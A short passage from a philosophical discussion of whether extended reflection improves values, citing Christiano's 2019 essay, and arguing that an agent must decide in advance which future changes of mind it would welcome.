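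Another commenter thought it bizarre to dictate a change of purpose to beings who will live billions of years from now and know much better what they want. But more thought may not always improve a person's values. In the discussion of his 2019 essay, Christiano allows that even a version of himself that had reflected at length might be selfish and opposed to what he wants now. An agent that hopes its descendants will learn something must therefore decide in advance which changes of mind it would welcome, and its instructions about those changes must also survive the expansion.
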